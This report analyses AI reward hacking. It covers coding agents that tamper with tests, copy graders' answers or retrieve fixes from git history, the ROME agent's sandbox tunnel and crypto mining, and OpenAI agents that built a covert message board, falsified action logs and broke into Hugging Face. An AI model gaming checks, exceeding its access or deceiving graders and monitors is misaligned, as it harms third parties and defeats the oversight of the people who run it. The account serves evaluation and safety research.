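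Accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some worried more about tone and style. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites four employees who said users of the winning version, called HH internally, were more likely to come back every day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of that investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. It adds that the March version, which OpenAI restored, also had problems with sycophancy.

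The general explanation is convincing, but the exact role of the thumbs signal is uncertain. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and described no experiment that removed only that signal. Georgetown Law noted three months later that the company had published no technical details of its fixes.

Some of OpenAI's later models mentioned goblins and gremlins far too often, especially when users chose a personality called "Nerdy". As Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* recounts, the company compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs that did not, and found that one reward signal scored answers that mentioned creatures higher than otherwise similar answers. It removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause,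 and employees who tested the model noticed the goblins immediately.

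## Coding agents that take the answer instead of working it out

A *coding agent* is a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. Most training runs the agent's code against tests instead of scoring it with a reward model, and rewards the agent when the code passes. Because the agent can search the whole computer, it can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem.

### How a bug fix becomes a task

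Programmers keep shared code in a *repository*, a folder that also stores earlier versions and a note on each change. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers turn a repository into a task for a coding agent. They find an issue, such as a bug report, that the project has since fixed, and set a copy of the repository back to the version just before the fix. They give the agent this snapshot and the text of the issue, then score its work with hidden tests that fail on the snapshot and pass with the real fix.

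The designer wants a correct fix and uses passing tests as a proxy for it. Suppose a function crashes on 29 February, and the hidden test checks only 29 February 2024. A patch that handles leap years passes, but so does one that handles only that date.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often tests leave such gaps. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, then ran each passing patch and the project's own fix to compare their behaviour. On 11 of 49 tasks from the standard benchmark SWE-bench Verified, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the real fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, this happened on about 28 tasks. One patch worked only for the file names that appeared in the test. A patch that behaves differently is not always wrong, however. For Sonnet 5.5,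 the difference appeared on a case mentioned in the issue in only about 11 of the 49 tasks.

Those patches came from deliberate attacks, but faulty patches also appear in real training data. Rajan examined 873 attempts whose code differed from the real fix. Developers had used these attempts to train an open coding agent because they passed the tests. In 19.4% of them, the patch and the real fix gave different answers on a case the issue describes. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, though no person checked its verdicts. One of these patches recognised the random numbers in the test and returned answers from a prepared table.

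### Three ways to take the answer

Agents have also passed without writing even a fake fix, by tampering with the tests, reading the grader's copy of the answer, or finding the project's published fix.

Tampering can mean editing or deleting a failing test, or making the program stop early and report success before the tests finish. The program GenProg repaired similarly deleted the files containing the correct answers.

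A coding agent can take the grader's answer when the people who build a task leave it on the machine where the agent works. In one task from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), the working folder contained the grader's files, including a complete reference solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro reused the solution's logic. Claude Opus 5 also matched its code to the solution, but it disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file.

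The published fix is often in the repository's version history. Git, the program usually used to keep this history, stores each saved version as a *commit*, and branch names point to particular commits. Resetting the repository to an old commit only moves a pointer, so the later commits stay in storage. Deleting a branch name also leaves its commits in place until a clean-up removes them. Unless the builders purge these later commits, the agent's folder contains the fix and a message explaining it. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports this fault in several benchmarks. An agent with internet access can also look up the fix on the project's website.

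*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on the models of the same name, used GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge to check 500 passing attempts at 89 tasks. The judge flagged 24 attempts, all on 10 of the tasks. In eight, the agent had read the expected answer in the task's setup files. In five others, it relied on correct results in files that came with the task, such as its version history, and in four it relied on the benchmark's solution, which it had downloaded. Only two involved manipulating the grader.

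### The first reports

The reported cases for modern coding agents begin in 2025. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, cites an OpenAI report that an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) of one of its "o" series reasoning models had hacked its rewards. OpenAI examined how well a second language model could detect the hacking from the submitted code or from the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes as it works.

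METR tested another model in the series, o3, before its release. According to OpenAI's April 2025 system card, o3 attempted to hack about 1% of its tasks. In one task, which was to speed up a calculation on a graphics processor, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, in some cases by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time. METR's June 2025 report on the behaviour described in the first section includes a run in which o3's code took the already computed correct answer from the running grader and returned it.

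Average rates of reward hacking were low, but the rate on a single task could be much higher. *EvilGenie* notes that METR found reward hacking in 18 of GPT-5's 789 attempts, or 2.3%. The rate for o3 was about 1% overall but 21% on the graphics task. Rogero reports that in early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack an early version of a test called MirrorCode in about 80% of its attempts, using various methods to try to steal the grading rubric. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

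### Searching when there is nothing to find

If agents take answers only because builders leave them within reach, removing the answers should end the behaviour. Gui tested agents in an environment with no answer to find, since the repositories contained no later commits and the agents had no internet access. The agents could read files but not change them, so their job was to study the code and propose a fix.

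The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui ran eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families three times on each task, or 480 runs, and used Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. To choose difficult tasks, Gui looked for rewards that varied a lot between attempts. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a chance $p$ of success, the standard deviation is

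$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, its standard deviation is 0.5 when a model succeeds half the time, 0.3 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. The actual rewards must have had a wider range, since one task's standard deviation was 1.025. A "hard" task here is therefore one that models solve only some of the time, and a task they never solve would not count as hard.

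Gui sorted the searches into three tiers by how far they went beyond ordinary engineering:

- At the lowest tier, an agent looks for the fix in later commits on named branches, or tries to fetch it from the project's website.
- At the middle tier, it goes through Git's raw storage for commits that no branch name points to.
- At the highest tier, it leaves the repository and searches the whole disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Probing the limits of the sandbox also counts here.

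Routine browsing of the history did not count, and neither did remembering a fix from training.

Nearly every model searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. In one run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to fix a fault in the Linux kernel's networking code. It reasoned that people who build benchmarks often copy a repository with its later history, so it looked for the fix in the branches and then in the raw storage. It also tried the internet and searched the disk. When it found nothing, it settled on a plan of its own. GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that FFmpeg had fixed the bug it was working on and tried to download the current code. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code it had.

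More models tended to search on harder tasks. Seven of the eight searched on the LLVM task with the standard deviation of 1.025, and two searched on another with a standard deviation of 0.698. No model searched on either of two simple tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label.

Gui records whether a model searched in any of its three runs, so these counts do not give a rate per run. The highest tier also includes listing the libraries installed on the machine, which a programmer might do for good reasons. Gui accepts this explanation for one task about a build failure, and it could apply to some of the others.

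Difficulty can't be the only reason agents look up answers, either. Jain (2026), of the coding company Cursor, audited Claude Opus 4.8 Max on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. Retrieved fixes therefore accounted for about 55 points of its 87.1% score. When Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%. Unless the model remembered many of the fixes from training, it could have worked out most of the ones it retrieved. Agents may look up an answer whenever that is easy, and search harder only when they are stuck.

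### Did training teach the shortcut?

Gui concludes that the searching is a "learned shortcut", which models picked up in training environments that leaked the answer. But the study observed only finished models and did not examine their training data. The models also searched an environment with no leak, but this is weak evidence of a habit, because searching is the only way to find out whether there is a leak.

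Other work supports parts of the argument. According to *Maco-RL* (2026), agents in training and in tests retrieved fixes from version history and copied leftover versions of the code to obtain rewards. The developers then removed these leaks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing similar leaks and grading work in a separate environment that the agent's changes could not reach. So at least some training environments have rewarded this shortcut. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two models on coding tasks with exploitable graders. Both learned to hack, and also did so in environments built differently from those used in training. Leaky training can therefore produce the behaviour, but this doesn't establish that it did so in the models Gui tested.

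Models could also have learned to look for existing fixes from text that programmers wrote, since doing so is good practice in ordinary programming. Persistence learned in sound training is another possible cause, as it was for METR's 2025 cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), on shortcuts in science benchmarks, also names reinforcement learning as a suspected cause but does not claim to have shown it, and calls for a controlled training experiment. Such an experiment could train copies of the same model on leaky and on clean environments, then compare how often they search for existing fixes in a sealed environment.

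Claude Opus 4.8 made no suspicious searches in Gui's tests, apart from some on the build-failure task that Gui considers legitimate. Gui takes this as a sign that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. In Jain's audit, however, the same model at its "Max" setting retrieved most of its successful fixes. The two set-ups differed in their tools, their tasks and whether an answer was available, so good behaviour in one is little evidence of good behaviour in the other.

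Instructions also make a large difference. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 300 tasks in nine programming languages, three times each. They ran the tasks with the usual instructions, then with an added paragraph telling the agent to build its own solution and not to use later commits, outside copies or memorised code. Three language models judged each run by majority vote. The table gives the results with internet access as percentages of runs.

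| Model and instructions | Tried a shortcut | Passed with help from one | Passed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, usual | 60.7 | 35.7 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, added paragraph | 14.2 | 2.9 | 73.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, usual | 84.7 | 63.9 | 87.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, added paragraph | 9.8 | 2.9 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, usual | 90.1 | 72.1 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, added paragraph | 13.8 | 5.7 | 76.9 |

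As with Opus, the total number of passes fell much less than the number that used a shortcut, so the models could do most of this work themselves. Under the usual instructions, cutting off the internet barely changed how often they tried to take a shortcut, with rates between 58.7% and 91.0%. If this is a habit from training, a paragraph of instructions can mostly suppress it. The remaining attempts are a reason not to rely on instructions alone, and Ludwig and colleagues still recommend strict isolation.

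### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR (2026) estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. In June 2026 it tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

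The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

How testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% under the usual rule, which counts cheats as failures. It is 80% if cheats count as successes and 60% if testers discard them. The model's horizon is below 16 hours under the usual rule and above 16 hours under the other two. Counting cheats as failures probably underrates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

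METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model that cheated less might worry METR more, since it could have learned to avoid detection.

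The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same behaviour in tests of hacking skill. A model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, and the rules limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a machine that was not the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train their models.

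In one case, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not reliably mention their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the relevant action, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI used another language model to read the full records, and it may have missed some attempts, so the rates are lower bounds.

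### When a shortcut counts as gaming

Researchers disagree about what counts as cheating. Ludwig and colleagues count an agent's writing a fix from memory as a shortcut, while Gui counts it as honest work. METR calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. AISI includes any action outside the task's scope, whether or not the model meant to deceive. It notes that models often described their cheating as allowed, possibly because they misunderstood the rules.

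In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess program. DeepSeek R1 and o3 often hacked the game by default, while the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play would not work.

In November 2026, Hoang repeated a later experiment with GPT-6 Astra (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). The prompt told the model it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" against a strong opponent, and that only a win would score. The chess engine Stockfish was available on the same machine. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

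Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition that limited them to the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the definition, didn't use the engine in any of five games, and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, because a model that used the engine 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five. But with each of three much shorter definitions, such as "Your own reasoning", Astra used the engine in 0 of 10 games. When the prompt itself said "your own reasoning", with no definition, Astra used the engine in 1 of 10.

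Hoang reads the original instruction as ambiguous. OpenAI trains Astra to use tools, so the model could reasonably have counted the available tools as part of its ability. The other reading is that Astra disregarded an obvious intention, and Hoang grants that a test of chess ability implies that the player chooses its own moves. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that an experimenter can try many wordings and keep the one that works, while someone who uses AI for real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

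The experiment does not show which reading is correct. A model that had misunderstood the first prompt would stop using the engine once the definition ruled it out, and so would a model that had understood the prompt but avoids only what a rule clearly excludes. Astra did not mention the engine, which fits the second reading slightly better, but a model that thought the engine was allowed might not have mentioned it either.

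The games count as objective gaming whatever the model understood, because the testers wanted to know how well Astra plays chess, and wins by Stockfish do not show that. The model's understanding matters more when choosing a remedy, since clearer instructions help only if the model misunderstood the original ones.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small experiment that repeated one of METR's tasks. The task required o3 to train a model, and o3 hacked it in all 10 runs. Telling o3 explicitly that it had to train its own model and could not copy the reference one made no difference, so unclear instructions were apparently not the problem. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the hacking to 3 runs out of 10.

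## Agents that left their sandbox: ROME and the Hugging Face intrusion

Most of the coding agents that took an answer found it on their own machine or on a public website. But two developers have reported agents that got out of their *sandbox*, the isolated computing environment meant to confine them. One group of agents then broke into another company's systems while trying to pass a test.

### Cryptocurrency mining on the training servers

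ROME is an open coding agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes an urgent early-morning meeting held after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing many calculations.

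The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's alerts with their own records, the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it. In one episode it opened a tunnel to an outside address, which could let someone outside get in past the firewall. It also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither the tunnel nor the mining was requested or needed for the tasks.

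These actions would count as objective gaming only if they raised a score or were an attempt to raise one. ROME's training tasks came with tests of the finished program, and mining cryptocurrency does not help a program pass its tests. *Let It Flow* calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, but it does not show that episodes with mining earned more reward than episodes without it.

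Press reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) presented the mining as a surprise, and writers have since explained it in different ways. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes mining as a way for the agent to achieve a high score, which goes further than the evidence in *Let It Flow*. An online essay, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, more cautiously suggests that computing power and lasting access are useful for many goals, and that the reward at least did not penalise the agent for acquiring them. That is possible, but *Let It Flow* does not report that the agent used the coins or the tunnel for anything.

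A third explanation doesn't require the agent to have had a goal. *sfv's Shortform* describes the case as an apparent escape attempt, but a reply to that post suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package. A tunnel out of Alibaba Cloud would be very useful to an outsider trying to get in, but almost useless to an agent already running there. The logs do not rule this out, because the agent would also have started the package installation. A list of the packages installed just before each alert would help test the idea. ROME's sandbox clearly failed, but until someone publishes such evidence, gaming is only a possible explanation.

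### Notes in a package store

The link to reward is much clearer in a case at OpenAI. The company's technical report of August 2026 traces the case to May, when OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI trained one of them to be especially persistent and to work well with other agents, and this model later drove most of the attack.

During training, many copies of a model work on separate tasks, each in its own sandbox. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but programming often requires extra software, so the agents could use Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's network that downloads software packages and keeps copies of them. OpenAI meant it only to supply packages. But the agents all shared it and could also write to it, so it was an unintended channel between sandboxes.

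On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it had no way to open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. After a long attempt, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files, which failed but happened to leave a file in Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents had found notes like this and begun to write their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from these notes to help exploit a flaw in Artifactory and reach the internet.

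OpenAI later searched its training records for related behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the stored library, copied the original and submitted the copy. It received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour, making this a plain case of learned exfiltration. In its reasoning, the agent wrote, "Could there be a grading integrity issue: We exfiltrated package, but allowed?" It then decided that it only needed to solve the task.

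In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time. The site had no setting for this. The agent explored its surroundings until it found a way to take full control of the machine, then changed the time directly, and training rewarded it for that too. This case is harder to judge than the copied library because the agent produced the result the instructions required and could not have done so through the site.

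According to OpenAI, probing of this kind became more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. Unauthorised messages between agents did not become more common overall, but a serious form, in which agents passed each other data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the messages began as a side effect of legitimate training. It teaches its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and some agents apparently carried the habit over to tasks that lacked the tool. The rising rates are consistent with reward strengthening the behaviour. But OpenAI measured them afterwards, with monitors it had adjusted to find what it already knew about, and it doesn't describe training the same model without the faulty tasks for comparison.

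### A request for help and an attack on Hugging Face

In late June and July, OpenAI tested the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives the agent a program with a known weakness, which it must use to break in and retrieve a flag, as in AISI's tests. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the most the models could do.

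The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety research group.

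On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the weakness it was supposed to use affected only data that the program then threw away. The agent had noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents used it too, so it created a folder with a request for help as its name. Other agents replied in the same way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

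Some agents began organising the others. One of them had the same task as the agent that had started the board but a much larger budget, and it took over that agent's notes. It then sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, such as announcing a "hold" before changing something that others depended on. In many cases they followed these rules sensibly, but one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

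By then agents had again found a way onto the internet, through a flaw in Artifactory that its makers did not know about. The agents suspected that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to their test. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login details openly visible online and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents discovered flaws in how Hugging Face processes datasets. These flaws let them read private information and then run their own commands on the company's servers.

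The attack spread quickly to over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand, and about 700 agents took part altogether. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator-level control over parts of its network. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

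Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the others on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until 20 July, while investigating an alert about agents that had meanwhile taken administrator control of one of its research clusters.

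### Tasks that no model had solved

No OpenAI model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Allowing for the number of tasks in each group, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

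The scoring helps explain this. ExploitGym gives credit for a flag, so on an impossible task an agent scores 0 whether it makes an honest attempt or correctly reports that the task cannot be done. A trick with a 1% chance of success then has a higher expected score than either. The agents could not learn this during the test, but the blocked tasks in May had posed the same problem during training, where a workaround could earn a reward.

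Other testers have seen agents respond similarly. Gui's agents mostly began searching for existing fixes after an honest attempt had stalled, and a set-up mistake had made the task impossible for the model that tried to reach AISI's testing systems.

Persistence also seems to have mattered. OpenAI ran the agents at several levels of reasoning effort, some far above what its customers can use, and agents at higher levels were more likely to join the message board. Because OpenAI set the levels, this is better evidence than a comparison of agents that happened to run for a long time. But an agent that works longer has more chances to find the board by accident, as well as more time to get stuck.

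Having an impossible task was not enough to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were only 20,000, and the tasks were evenly shared among them, about 4,400 had a task that no model had solved. At most 1,200 agents used the board, so most of those with such a task did not. Some may have given up, run out of budget or kept trying by honest means. The published accounts focus on the agents that used the board and give much less detail about the others.

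### Cheating a grader that was not in use

Within hours of the first message, the agents on the board worked out from public information how ExploitGym generates the flags that serve as answers to its tasks, so they could calculate the flag for any task. One agent then obtained its real flag and confirmed that the method worked.

The agents did not simply hand in the flags, because they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. The paper describes a second check of whether the agent got the flag by using the specified weakness. The agents expected a model to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. They thought this grader would find where the flag first appeared, so they called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its calculated flag, and some warned newcomers not to look.

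OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The table compares the grader that the agents expected with the one that OpenAI used.

| What the agent submits | Expected grader | Actual grader | Evidence of the skill being tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag obtained through the specified weakness | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Flag calculated from public information | Fail | Pass | No |
| Calculated flag with a convincing false record | Pass | Pass | No |

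An agent could therefore have passed by submitting its calculated flag on the first evening. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "failed metagame", using *metagaming* to mean explicit reasoning about how a test or training process assigns scores. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get past a check that did not exist, and the attack did not raise their scores.

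The missing check may also have affected OpenAI's count of unsolved tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. That would be at least 269 tasks, yet only 198 had no correct answer. If the estimate is right, models had given correct flags for 70 or more tasks that have no legitimate solution, and a grader that checks only the flag would have accepted them.

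Much of the agents' work went into deceiving the imagined grader. They explored three approaches:

- They built easier versions of the target programs, and tried to get the test to load these in place of the originals.
- They looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions.
- They tried to learn how the grader ran, so that they could interfere with it.

The agents made some progress on each. Some learned to make the record show one command while the computer carried out another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators studied, or about 7%, contain such false entries. All the false entries they found were small trials, and they saw no agent succeed in erasing evidence that it had already seen its flag. To study the grader, some agents left behind small programs that would report to the board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running.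 One of these programs revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader.

The agents discussed their deception openly in their chains of thought, which they seem to have assumed the grader would not read. In every case the investigators saw where agents wrote about falsifying records, they meant to fool the automatic grader, not a person. The clearest attempts to mislead people were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious files on Hugging Face.

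Checking how an agent got its answer normally improves a test, since it catches the calculated flag in the second row of the table. These agents expected such a check and tried to fake a legitimate solution rather than give up, which took far more ambitious hacking. If they had known how the test was really scored, they would probably have submitted their flags and stopped. The results would then have been worthless as a measure of hacking skill, but the agents would not have broken into Hugging Face.

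The attack also differs from the earlier cases because there was no suspicious score. The boat in CoastRunners and the programs that GenProg produced could be detected because they scored too well. Here the attempt itself was the unwanted behaviour, so only someone who looked at the agents' actions could have discovered it.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI and the outside investigators explain the attack differently. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Its technical report in August still says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. OpenAI's accompanying post calls this a primary driver but adds that most agents already had the correct flag.

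Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked. They had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label the reasons each one gave, which could be several. The model labeled 97 agents as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, 66 as wanting login details or access that might be useful to everyone, and 25 as following an assignment. When it had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

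These figures are rough. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail, and they point out that the two main reasons overlap. A record of someone else's attempt might contain a working solution, and it might also show how the grader had treated that attempt. Some agents had no clear plan. The first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, for example, reasoned that old records might be of interest even if every attempt in them had failed.

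The order of events supports the investigators' view better than the percentages do. The agents could calculate their flags on the night of 8 July and found the Hugging Face login details on 10 July, so most of them cannot have lacked the answer itself. OpenAI's version does fit some agents, such as one that broke into another company's hacking test on 9 July, which a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, in case an earlier agent there had solved its task. "Solution" can also mean a legitimate way of getting the flag, which an agent with a difficult but possible task would still have needed.

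What would have prevented the attack depends on which explanation is correct. Storing the answers somewhere safer could have helped if the agents broke in to steal them, but it would have made little difference if the agents had already calculated their own.

### Agents that gave up their own score

Reward hacking explains why an agent would cheat on its own task, but it less easily explains why many agents spent effort on other agents' tasks or took risks that could only harm their own results.

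The programs that reported on the grader, for example, ran only after an agent had submitted its work, when the information could no longer help that agent, and a fault in them could have made the agent fail. Other agents agreed to shut down their own target programs to see whether an easier version would load instead, though they had almost no chance of completing the task if the experiment failed. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated before ending its run for an experiment, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

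As that remark suggests, part of the explanation may be that these agents had little to lose, since many had an impossible task or considered themselves poisoned. But that doesn't explain why they helped others, so something else must have encouraged it. A likely source is OpenAI's collaboration training, which rewarded agents for working together on a shared task. The habit may have carried over to agents with separate tasks. The investigators were not allowed to look into this, because the agreed scope of their work excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

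Agents also influenced what other agents were willing to do. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and carried on, although nobody entitled to give permission had done so.

The transcripts show that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A misunderstanding of the rules cannot explain this, so the evidence of awareness is stronger than in most reported cases. A few agents refused to take part. Others objected to particular tactics. For example, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation. These objections rarely changed what the group did. The investigators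 found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

### How far the investigation could reach

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of their data came from 7 July or later. They could not run the research model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

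The investigators needed this access because the transcripts were far too long to read. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although it was one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later, and it tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They found no sign that it had lied, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

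OpenAI estimated that the roughly 285 transcripts available on the investigators' first two visits covered only about 30% of the messages about the attack. On the third visit it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some the investigators already had. The investigators then traced 100 random messages and matched 99 to an agent in their collection. The account of what happened on the board from 8 to 13 July is therefore fairly complete, although the motives are uncertain. The investigation did not cover the events of May, the copied library or the rising rates during training, so OpenAI is the only source for those.

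### The same models with customer safeguards

The agents in the test lacked several protections that OpenAI gives to the models it sells. To find out how much this mattered, the company later built another test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. Adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than 100-fold. In its technical report, OpenAI gives a similar figure for Codex, its coding product, and calls the experiments preliminary.

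A large effect is plausible, since adding one paragraph greatly reduced shortcuts in the coding tests by Ludwig and colleagues. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so it is unclear which helped. OpenAI's phrase "could fall" also describes a favourable result, and OpenAI does not give the rates.

Even a 100-fold reduction, which would have left 7 attackers instead of 700, might not have prevented the attack, because very few agents made the decisive discoveries. One agent found both the login details and the first way to read private data from Hugging Face, and another was the first to run commands there. But seven agents might never have found each other or built a message board, and the two that made the discoveries relied on work that others had shared.

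OpenAI was also not using its chain-of-thought monitors on this test. In these monitors, a model reads other models' reasoning and reports anything suspicious. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but someone would still have had to act on the alert. On 27 June, a different security tool had led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

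## Why the best solution under a proxy differs from the intended one

Systems as different as a map-drawing network, an agent playing a boat-racing game and a group of hacking agents have all pursued their scores in ways their designers did not want. Several arguments explain why this happens so often. They rest on different assumptions, and more than one can apply to the same system.

### Many solutions fit the same data

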